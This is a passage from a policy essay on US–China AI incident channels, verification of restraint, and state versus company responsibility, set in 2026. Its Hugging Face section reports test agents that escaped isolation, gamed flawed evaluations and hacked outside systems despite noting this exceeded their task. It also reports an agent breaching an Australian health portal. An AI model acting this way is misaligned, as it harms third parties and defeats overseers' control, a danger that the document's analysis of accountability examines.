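A near miss that spring suggests why they needed it. According to a CNN report relayed by Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an American military analyst used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship during the conflict with Iran. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were unaware of the incident.

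The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the United States proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the talks left out American controls on chip exports, which probably made an agreement easier.

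Trump and Xi accepted the idea during Xi's state visit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two governments' announcements, which match almost word for word. Both announce a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026).

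The channel still had no rules a week after the summit, when Brown (2026) reported in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* that Bessent still planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would agree. He told Axios that the September talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks. He also thought China had become more worried about its own models after one of them, Kimi, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

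### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. What they agreed there about AI depends on who is describing it.

Trump announced that he and Xi wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Bessent was more specific the next day, describing an agreement that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

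Thorbecke quotes China's official account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) also reports that Xi called for human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between them.

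Neither government included the military agreement in a written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work. If Bessent described it correctly, the Shenzhen agreement covers much more than the 2024 Lima statement, but it is weaker in form because both governments published the Lima commitment.

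Bessent's descriptions also differ, moving from "any military decisions" to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the broadest version and comply with the narrowest. Sending forces to board the Chinese cargo ship would have complied with all three, because humans gave the orders, even though they were acting on an AI error. A useful rule would have to cover the information that people rely on, for example by requiring an analyst to check any AI finding against another source before troops move.

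*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Those disputes alone shouldn't count against the talks, since the Cold War superpowers were pointing missiles at each other when they signed their agreements.

### The AI channel and the Cold War agreements

The AI channel resembles the 1963 hotline more than any of the later agreements. A comparison shows how much the two governments have still to settle:

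| Question | Cold War agreements | The US–China AI channel, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as an incident? | The 1971 agreement listed possible detonations, unidentified objects and interference with warning systems | No definition |
| Who must report? | The government that has the accident or detects the danger | No duty to report |
| How fast? | Immediately, or beforehand for missile tests and dangerous naval exercises | No deadline |
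| How do the parties check? | Yearly naval meetings; satellites and a commission for the ABM Treaty; nothing for the 1971 and 1973 agreements | No method |
| Do third states hear of it? | The 1973 agreement let either side tell allies and the UN, but didn't require it | No provision |

The definition of an incident may be the hardest of these to agree on. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't provide one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that outsiders don't know what notifications each side would owe. Huxiu identifies an underlying dispute over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. If each government decides for itself, an embarrassed government can decide that nothing serious has happened, as may have occurred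 with the false alarms of 1979 and 1983. If the other government decides, it could demand reports on everything its rival's laboratories do.

The two superpowers could agree to report a list of observable events, such as an AI agent entering a foreign government's computers without permission or a developer losing control of a copy of a frontier model. Officials would then have less room to argue about whether an event was serious.

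In some ways, a fast warning matters more than it did in 1971. An AI agent can copy itself or attack thousands of computers in minutes, so a warning the next morning might be useless. Governments are also slower to learn about AI accidents than about nuclear ones. An army knows when it has lost a warhead, but a private laboratory will usually know about an escaped agent before its government does. A US promise to warn China immediately would do little good if the company took three weeks to tell the US government.

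Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, offer a sensible way to fill most of these gaps. They recommend a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents. They model it on an existing agreement under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They think such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. This view fits the Cold War record fairly well.

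Even this version would leave out most of the people at risk. After OpenAI's agents got into German and Australian systems, Washington could have used a perfect channel to inform Beijing without telling Germany. The Center on International Cooperation calls the channel a "narrow" deal, and notes that 128 of 194 speakers raised AI in the General Assembly's debate that September, up from five delegations four years earlier. Many governments evidently want to be told about such incidents.

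A better precedent for them is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which states adopted after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a state that has a nuclear accident to promptly notify the countries the accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sweden had detected radiation from Chernobyl at one of its own power plants before the Soviet government announced the accident. A similar convention for AI would give affected countries a right to be warned, rather than treating warnings as a courtesy between rivals.

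### What a duty of restraint would add

A hotline helps governments deal with danger after it appears. Restraint means creating less of it, as the test ban and the ABM Treaty did. A leading AI state that accepted such a duty would have to limit at least some of what it now does:

- *Training.* It might stop training models above a certain level of capability until its laboratories could show that they can contain them.
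- *Military use.* It might keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and ban autonomous agents from attacking a rival's nuclear command systems.
- *Deployment.* It might forbid companies to release a frontier model, or use one heavily in their own research, before outside testers had examined it.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) recommends that the two governments discuss restraint, starting with a shared definition of urgent safety concerns. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits, arguing that a rival could use them to catch up with the United States. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as warnings.

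The second example is strong evidence for part of R Street's case. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and the convention provided for no inspections that could have exposed it. But this only shows the danger of limits that nobody can check. The United States caught the Soviet violation of the ABM Treaty by satellite and got the radar taken down. The case against restraint in AI therefore depends heavily on whether the parties could catch each other cheating.

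### Why verification is the hard part

The test ban's negotiators had a similar problem. The United States wanted more inspections of suspicious tremors than the Soviet Union would accept, so the treaty left out underground tests and banned the kinds that other countries could detect from a distance. The main difficulty with AI is that most dangerous activity looks harmless from outside.

Satellites can find a large data centre, but its computing capacity is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's highest estimate for Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus was about four times its lowest. Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether the chips were being used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. An inspector inside the building could learn more, but might also learn how to copy the model, which gives both governments a reason to refuse entry.

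Limits on military AI are even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army could remove the approval requirement by changing the software on the first day of a war.

Tests before deployment leave more evidence, since a developer can publish the results or let outsiders repeat the tests. A column in Jewish World Review cites the research group Concordia's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results alongside any release in the previous year. More reporting would be an easy improvement, but it wouldn't reveal a stronger model that a company had trained and kept to itself.

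An agreement is safe to keep only if each side can detect cheating before the cheater gains much from it. The Krasnoyarsk radar took years to build, and the United States found it well before it could work. Suppose a forbidden training run takes four months and inspectors need six months from its start to be confident that it happened. The cheater would have the finished model two months before anyone could accuse it. The parties could speed up inspections, or limit something slower and more visible, such as building very large data centres. A limit on construction would be cruder, because it would also prevent harmless uses, and it would not affect chips already installed.

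Countries outside the rivalry could help with the secrecy problem. In 1986 the leaders of six countries, including Sweden, Mexico and India, offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. Inspectors from such countries might similarly examine data centres and report only whether each government was keeping to the agreed limit. The superpowers would have to trust the inspectors with secrets, but a country like Sweden would have less use for a stolen American model than China would, and Sweden's own people would be safer if the limit held.

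Some restraint needs no verification because it makes a state safer even if its rival doesn't follow. Examples include keeping unreliable AI out of the state's missile-warning system and testing models before its ministries use them. Fear of cheating can justify rejecting limits that a rival could exploit, but not neglecting these precautions.

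## American and Chinese claims to be the responsible AI power

Either government could take those precautions now without waiting for the other, and each already claims to be acting responsibly on AI. Bukovansky and colleagues argue that such a claim creates a special role only if other states accept it. Those states therefore have good reason to ask what each government means by responsibility and whether it acts accordingly.

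### How "responsible" became a diplomatic word

Madeleine Albright called the United States the "indispensable nation" in February 1998, while defending a threat to bomb Iraq for obstructing UN weapons inspectors. She argued that if America had to use force, it was because it was America. On this view, the responsibility comes from what the United States is, so it's hard to see what the country could do to lose it.

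Robert Zoellick, the US deputy secretary of state, attached conditions when he applied the idea to China in September 2005. China had already joined most major international organisations, and he urged it to become a "responsible stakeholder", meaning a state that works to sustain the system it has prospered under. Among other things, he wanted China to press North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programmes and to stop the theft of foreign companies' designs. Many of these requests were reasonable, but Washington had chosen them and would also judge whether China had met them.

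China already had its own phrase, *fuzeren de daguo*, or "responsible great power". (Official translators prefer "major country", which sounds less like a claim to rank.) Chinese leaders began using the phrase in the late 1990s, around the time of the Asian financial crisis. China's neighbours had let their currencies fall, which made their exports cheaper, but China kept its own steady. Devaluing would have helped Chinese exporters and probably deepened the crisis. China also had selfish reasons for not devaluing, but other governments could see that it had given something up for the sake of regional stability. Whether a state visibly gives something up for the sake of others is a fairly good test of responsibility, and it can be applied to AI.

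### The American claim

In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safeguards on AI systems and help for poorer countries to share the benefits. It wasn't binding and didn't cover military uses. The Assembly adopted it without a vote, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored it. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that its members had chosen "to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us".

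The Trump administration dropped most of this approach. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI that China signed. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed selling allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, tightening controls on chip exports, and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan also proposed research on controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national-security risks, but the United States would design and run these safeguards itself. By September 2026 Trump and his science adviser were telling the UN that they opposed global regulation.

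This policy rests on the lesser-evil argument for racing, plus the claim that American companies answer to courts, reporters and voters, while Chinese companies answer to a one-party state. On this view, the United States meets its responsibility by staying ahead, and a global rule that slowed it down would make everyone less safe.

The point about courts and reporters has some merit. But an American company's six-month lead protects people in Peru only if the company uses some of that time for testing, and a government that values the lead above all else has a reason to discourage this. Peruvians also can't vote in the American elections that can completely change American AI policy. A government that welcomed American leadership in March 2024 because of the UN resolution would have found that policy quite different two years later.

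### The Chinese claim

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan presented AI as an international public good, gave the UN the central role in governing it, and promised developing countries help with infrastructure and skills. It also proposed testing systems for risk and sharing information about threats. A year earlier, China had led its own General Assembly resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and the United States had supported it.

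After the plan, Chinese authorities issued more detailed guidance. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that they released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. It updates their classification of AI risks and recommends technical and administrative ways to reduce them. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China takes part in governing AI with "a responsible attitude".

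China's most ambitious step has been the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica signed at the end of the month, which brings the total to 37, or about a fifth of the UN's members.

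According to the ministry's announcement, the organisation aims to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The announcement mentions no power to inspect a member's models or halt a dangerous project, and it gives no date for the agreement to take effect. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Guterres told the same audience that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His remark applies to Beijing as much as to Washington, though Chinese officials may have heard it as a criticism of Washington.

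Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, gives the fullest argument for the Chinese position in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. She starts from a book on AI by Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, which urged China and the United States to learn each other's red lines. She argues that because the two countries lead the world in AI, their choices will shape everyone's future, and both therefore bear a significant responsibility. If they fail to cooperate, she warns, both will suffer and "humanity will pay the price".

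So far this is even-handed, and it fits Goodin's principle that we owe more to people who depend on our choices. But Fu then accuses the United States of narrow self-interest for restricting China's access to technology, and lists many Chinese measures as evidence of China's sense of responsibility. They include eight ethical principles from 2019, several position papers, regulations on generative AI, plans for more than 50 technical standards, and the signing of the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. Some of these are useful, but none is a case where China held back a capability it could have had. Fu also mentions no Chinese accident or mistake.

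Her best example is a smaller project, in which scholars at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have worked together since 2019 on rules for AI weapons, including a ban on using them against nuclear power plants and large dams. The project has no official force, but it has continued even as relations between the two governments have worsened.

### Xi at the White House

On 24 September 2026, during his state visit to Washington, Xi told reporters and guests that "we have both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). Trump had posted earlier that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper took to mean that he still opposed guardrails. The visit was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

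In this sentence, Xi answers three of Loke's four questions about responsibility. The responsible parties are apparently China and the United States, because they are capable. Like the American statement at Rio in 1992, this bases responsibility on capacity and leaves out any harm the two countries might cause. They are responsible for *developing* AI as well as managing it, so a government could build a more powerful system and call that doing its duty.

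Xi didn't say to whom the responsibility is owed. Bystander states could ask for warnings and inspections if it's owed to everyone, but for much less if each government owes it only to its own people or to the other government. Xi claimed a duty and said nothing about a permission to endanger others, so a defender of AI privileges can't derive step 4 from his statement.

### Rules at home

China has more binding national rules on AI than the United States. Under measures from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content.

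These rules protect foreigners less than they might seem to. The 2023 measures don't apply to research, or to systems that a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model, or sell one only abroad, without breaking the measures. Regulators also spend much of their effort on political content, which protects the Communist Party more than the public in China or abroad. The new safety framework deals more directly with dangerous AI, but it consists of recommendations.

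In the United States, federal testing of frontier models is voluntary, and Congress has passed none of the bills that would change this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to state officials. The law constrains most of the leading companies, but the Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, so it can hardly cite California's as evidence of its own responsibility.

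### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, arguing mainly that they could strengthen the Chinese military. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its better chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. That payment does not reduce any risk that the chips would strengthen the Chinese military.

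AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that the United States tightened the controls again on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen three days later.

China has long complained about such controls. In November 2025 the World Internet Conference attributed export controls and "technological blockades" to a zero-sum mindset that weakens cooperation on safety. Eleven months later China's commerce ministry proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It would exempt technology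 that is already public. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

Export controls can be responsible. A company that refuses to sell a tool for designing pathogens gives up revenue and makes everyone safer. One way to judge a control is to ask whether the government would keep it if it had no rival. The American chip controls mostly fail this test because they target particular countries and allow sales of the same chips to customers elsewhere who could also misuse them. The Chinese draft does a little better because it lists technologies, though Beijing may also want to keep its best ones from American competitors.

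Other countries bear some of the burden of both policies. Riso (2026) argues in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that an American order restricting Anthropic's frontier models showed Europeans that a single decision could end their access to advanced AI. Such an order might be justified if a model were dangerous enough, but an ally that had been told to rely on American technology would reasonably want to know the reason and have some say before the next order.

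### Incidents, weapons and outside review

Foreigners know more about American AI accidents than about Chinese ones, but that doesn't show that American companies have more of them. News of OpenAI's break-ins came mostly from the company and from one of the victims, Australia, so the American government can't take much credit for the openness. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, which is faster than most American rules require, but the authorities don't have to tell anyone abroad. Even the account of Kimi's data leak came from an American official, Bessent.

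On military AI, both governments have accepted principles that barely restrict them. A 2012 American directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and in some cases the appropriate level might be close to none. China told UN talks in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately and that keep learning by themselves. Few generals would want such a weapon, so China could accept the ban and still build nearly any autonomous weapon it had a use for.

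Other countries have asked for somewhat more. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a set of principles for its use, but the United States and China declined. The two countries later held bilateral talks about keeping humans in control.

China voted for the UN's scientific panel on AI and the United States voted against it, which makes China look more open to outside review. But the panel can't enter laboratories, so supporting it committed China to very little. Neither government has agreed to foreign inspection of its frontier developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested models from both countries, but its access depended mainly on the companies' choices.

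If the test of responsibility is a visible sacrifice like China's in the 1990s, neither government has done much to meet it. The American chip controls reduce American companies' sales, but their main purpose is to preserve a lead. A government would make a clearer sacrifice if it ordered its own leading company to delay a profitable model because of the danger to people abroad.

### What people in other countries think

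The best surveys of whom people trust to regulate AI effectively come from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Distrust of both leading AI states was more common than trust, at 48 per cent for the United States and 60 per cent for China.

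China did much better in Pew's next survey. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a study of 37 countries, but Pew asked the trust question in only some of them. Across seven middle-income countries, a median of 43 per cent trusted China on AI, compared with 35 per cent for the United States and 34 per cent for the EU, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). China came first in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

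*China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, announced that China was the most trusted of the three across 12 countries and regions. But the 2025 and 2026 surveys don't show that the world's trust moved from America to China in a year, because their figures cover different groups of countries. The 2025 figures included Japan, where only 7 per cent trusted China, and ten European countries, while the 2026 medians came from middle-income countries alone. Part of the difference may still be real, since a researcher at Pew told reporters that views of China had improved in many middle-income countries.

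These answers may also have little to do with AI. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people who liked the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 per cent of those who didn't. For China the figures were 55 and 21 per cent. Most people have presumably never read an American executive order or a Chinese safety framework, so they judge the country as a whole. Pew also finished its 2026 interviews in June, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before any country had signed up to China's new organisation.

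*The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a poll of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. Most thought China was ahead of the United States in AI capability, but China still trailed on trust. They were probably wrong about capability, given the American lead in both chips and models, but the result fits Bull's view that power doesn't bring recognition by itself. A broader survey that September found trust in the leadership of both countries falling. *Global survey finds sinking trust in US, Chinese leadership* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes the person who commissioned it as saying that people "are no longer asking what do the Americans think" about global problems.

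None of these polls measured whether people would accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from a country they trusted. Someone in Dhaka might trust China to write sensible rules because she expects those rules to reduce the danger to her. Even in the 2026 survey, only a minority, 43 per cent, trusted China.

Governments' choices of which groups to join are also hard to interpret. According to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), the founders of China's organisation included Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, which were unlikely to follow an American lead in any case. The choices of Brazil, Serbia and the ten African founders are more informative, because these countries had more freedom to choose. But *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports that China's foreign minister welcomed all parties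 a month before the signing, so most of the world's governments could have become founders and didn't. Some of them may have been waiting to see what the organisation would do.

A country can also join more than one group. Georgia signed the European-led treaty on AI and human rights on the day it opened in September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. It signed China's agreement less than two years later. Georgia's government had fallen out with the EU in between, so it may have changed sides, but the database records no withdrawal from the first treaty. A country's public can also trust more than one power to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, more people in Kenya, Nigeria and Indonesia trusted China to do so than distrusted it, and at least half in each country trusted the United States and the EU as well.

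## Who bears the responsibility when private firms build frontier AI

Pew asked about trust in governments, but governments don't build frontier AI. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and a few other companies decide how large a model to train, how to contain it and when to sell it. Bull's theory doesn't obviously cover them. He gave special duties to states, and in his time states owned the most dangerous technology, such as nuclear missiles, which only a government's own officers can launch.

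A defender of AI privileges must therefore show that the leading AI states control the companies, since those states could not otherwise carry out special duties over AI. The defender must also show that any permission to impose risk passes from the state to the companies, since the companies would use it.

### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Courts and governments rely on them heavily, although they aren't a treaty. Under the articles, conduct is a wrongful act of a state only if it is attributable to that state and breaches one of the state's obligations.

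What soldiers and ministers do in their official roles counts as the state's conduct. What a private company does normally doesn't, even if the company has its headquarters and all its staff in that state. Three of the articles make exceptions:

- *Article 5* covers a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm whose guards run a prison.
- *Article 8* covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.
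- *Article 11* covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

The International Court of Justice set a strict test for control in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The United States had financed, armed and trained the rebels, but the Court didn't treat their abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By the same reasoning, a policy of winning the AI race isn't an instruction to break into a particular computer. Article 8 would probably apply if the Pentagon hired a company to penetrate a foreign network.

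A state's adoption of private conduct is easier to recognise. The International Court of Justice didn't attribute the militants' initial seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 to Iran. But it treated the occupation as Iran's own act from the point when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it.

Iran was also responsible for the first days, because it had a duty to protect the embassy and did nothing. In cases like this, the state is responsible for its own failure, not for what the private group did. States also have a more general duty to prevent serious harm from their territory to other countries. That duty is probably a better basis than attribution for a complaint about an AI accident.

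Governments can agree to take on more responsibility for private firms, as they have in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their private companies' activities there and requires states to authorise and supervise them. A 1972 convention adds that a launching state must pay for damage on the ground whether or not anyone was at fault. So if a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida falls on a house in Australia, the United States owes compensation. No comparable treaty would make the United States pay if one of SpaceX's AI models shut down an Australian hospital.

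### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, including an internal one, could exploit software flaws. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test, and they began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, even though they wrote in their reasoning that this was outside their assignment.

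Hugging Face thought the agents were after the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other public models, data or applications.

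OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, published a report in August and let outsiders investigate. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety groups, worked at its offices for six days in total. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the range of dates and could redact anything that wasn't already public. The investigation left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. METR also admits that it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

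The findings are still good evidence. The investigators saw more than a thousand transcripts and reported that, apart from redactions they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they could examine only what OpenAI allowed, whereas American air-crash investigators don't need Boeing's permission to inspect its records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would instead like inquiries, possibly lasting months, that trace the misbehaviour to its source and check whether the developer's remedy would work.

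A group of American state attorneys general then demanded transparency from OpenAI and accused it of failing to test its technology responsibly (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

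OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If that's true, it is a reason to sue or regulate the other laboratories as well, and it makes the attack harder to describe as unforeseeable.

California wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, about the value of METR's free use of the models. A court could count violations differently, such as one for each misled customer, and the orders probably matter more than the penalty. They could also make people in Lima safer, but Bonta represents Californians and could settle the case without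 consulting anyone in Peru.

### The Australian health database

Because Hugging Face is an American company, the attack on it raised fewer questions between states than the Australian case, in which an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the break-in on 23 September. *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (ABC News, 2026) dates the break-in to 18 July, while *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) dates it to June. The agent reached aggregate figures and file names but no patient records, according to *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026).

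OpenAI told the government on 10 September, at least 54 days after the event, by emailing a department's general address. Officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them twelve days later. The government closed the portal and moved the data. Its inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's security agencies had noticed nothing.

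Albanese telephoned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to complain. If an American military drone had crashed into the health department, he would presumably have called Washington. Under the Commission's articles, Australia would have trouble attributing the agent's break-in to the United States, because OpenAI wasn't exercising governmental authority, nobody has shown that the American government ordered the break-in, and that government hasn't adopted it as its own. Even if Australia could establish attribution, it would still have to show a breach, and governments disagree about whether a minor intrusion into a foreign computer violates sovereignty.

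### The state, the company or both

International law leaves open who *ought* to bear the responsibility. One answer is the home state, which can compel every company on its territory, negotiate with other governments, and pay when a company can't. But if only the state were responsible, OpenAI's managers could risk Australians' safety and leave American taxpayers to pay for any harm.

A second answer is that the company is responsible. OpenAI chose the test, ran it and could have stopped it, so it bears what Miller calls outcome responsibility. But a company can't bind its rivals or sign a treaty with China. It may also have far less money than a disaster would cost.

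The most convincing answer is that the company and the state are both responsible, for different things. The company owes care, prompt disclosure and repair. The state must make sure its companies meet these duties, and must cover what they can't pay. If the state acts as a guarantor in this way, sharing responsibility need not lead each party to wait for the other, which is the usual worry. The guarantee doesn't reduce the company's duties, just as a daughter still owes all of her loan when her father guarantees it.

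The company pauses of autumn 2026 support this answer because they show that companies can reduce the danger by themselves, so they can't say that the responsibility belongs only to their government. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Congress had passed no law requiring either pause.

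But the pauses also show why companies can't bear the responsibility alone. OpenAI decided when its pause would end, and rivals were free to keep training in the meantime. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), by one of the group's researchers, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down. That is much longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China, which only the American government could make.

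Company heads seem to accept some of this. On 23 September, three days into his company's pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that companies should build a system only if they have strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. According to Xinhua, Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents had done. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the major choices about frontier AI belong to democratic processes, and that the federal government has capabilities no company can match, such as access to classified intelligence.

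Company heads asked states for rules, and at the same meeting the United States, which had the most power over their companies, said it opposed global governance. It could still regulate those companies at home without the UN, but in December 2026 it was mostly asking them to regulate themselves.

### What Washington asks of the companies

At the White House in September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December, each is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal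 standards for those controls. The deadlines are useful, but the commitments remain voluntary, the companies write the standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

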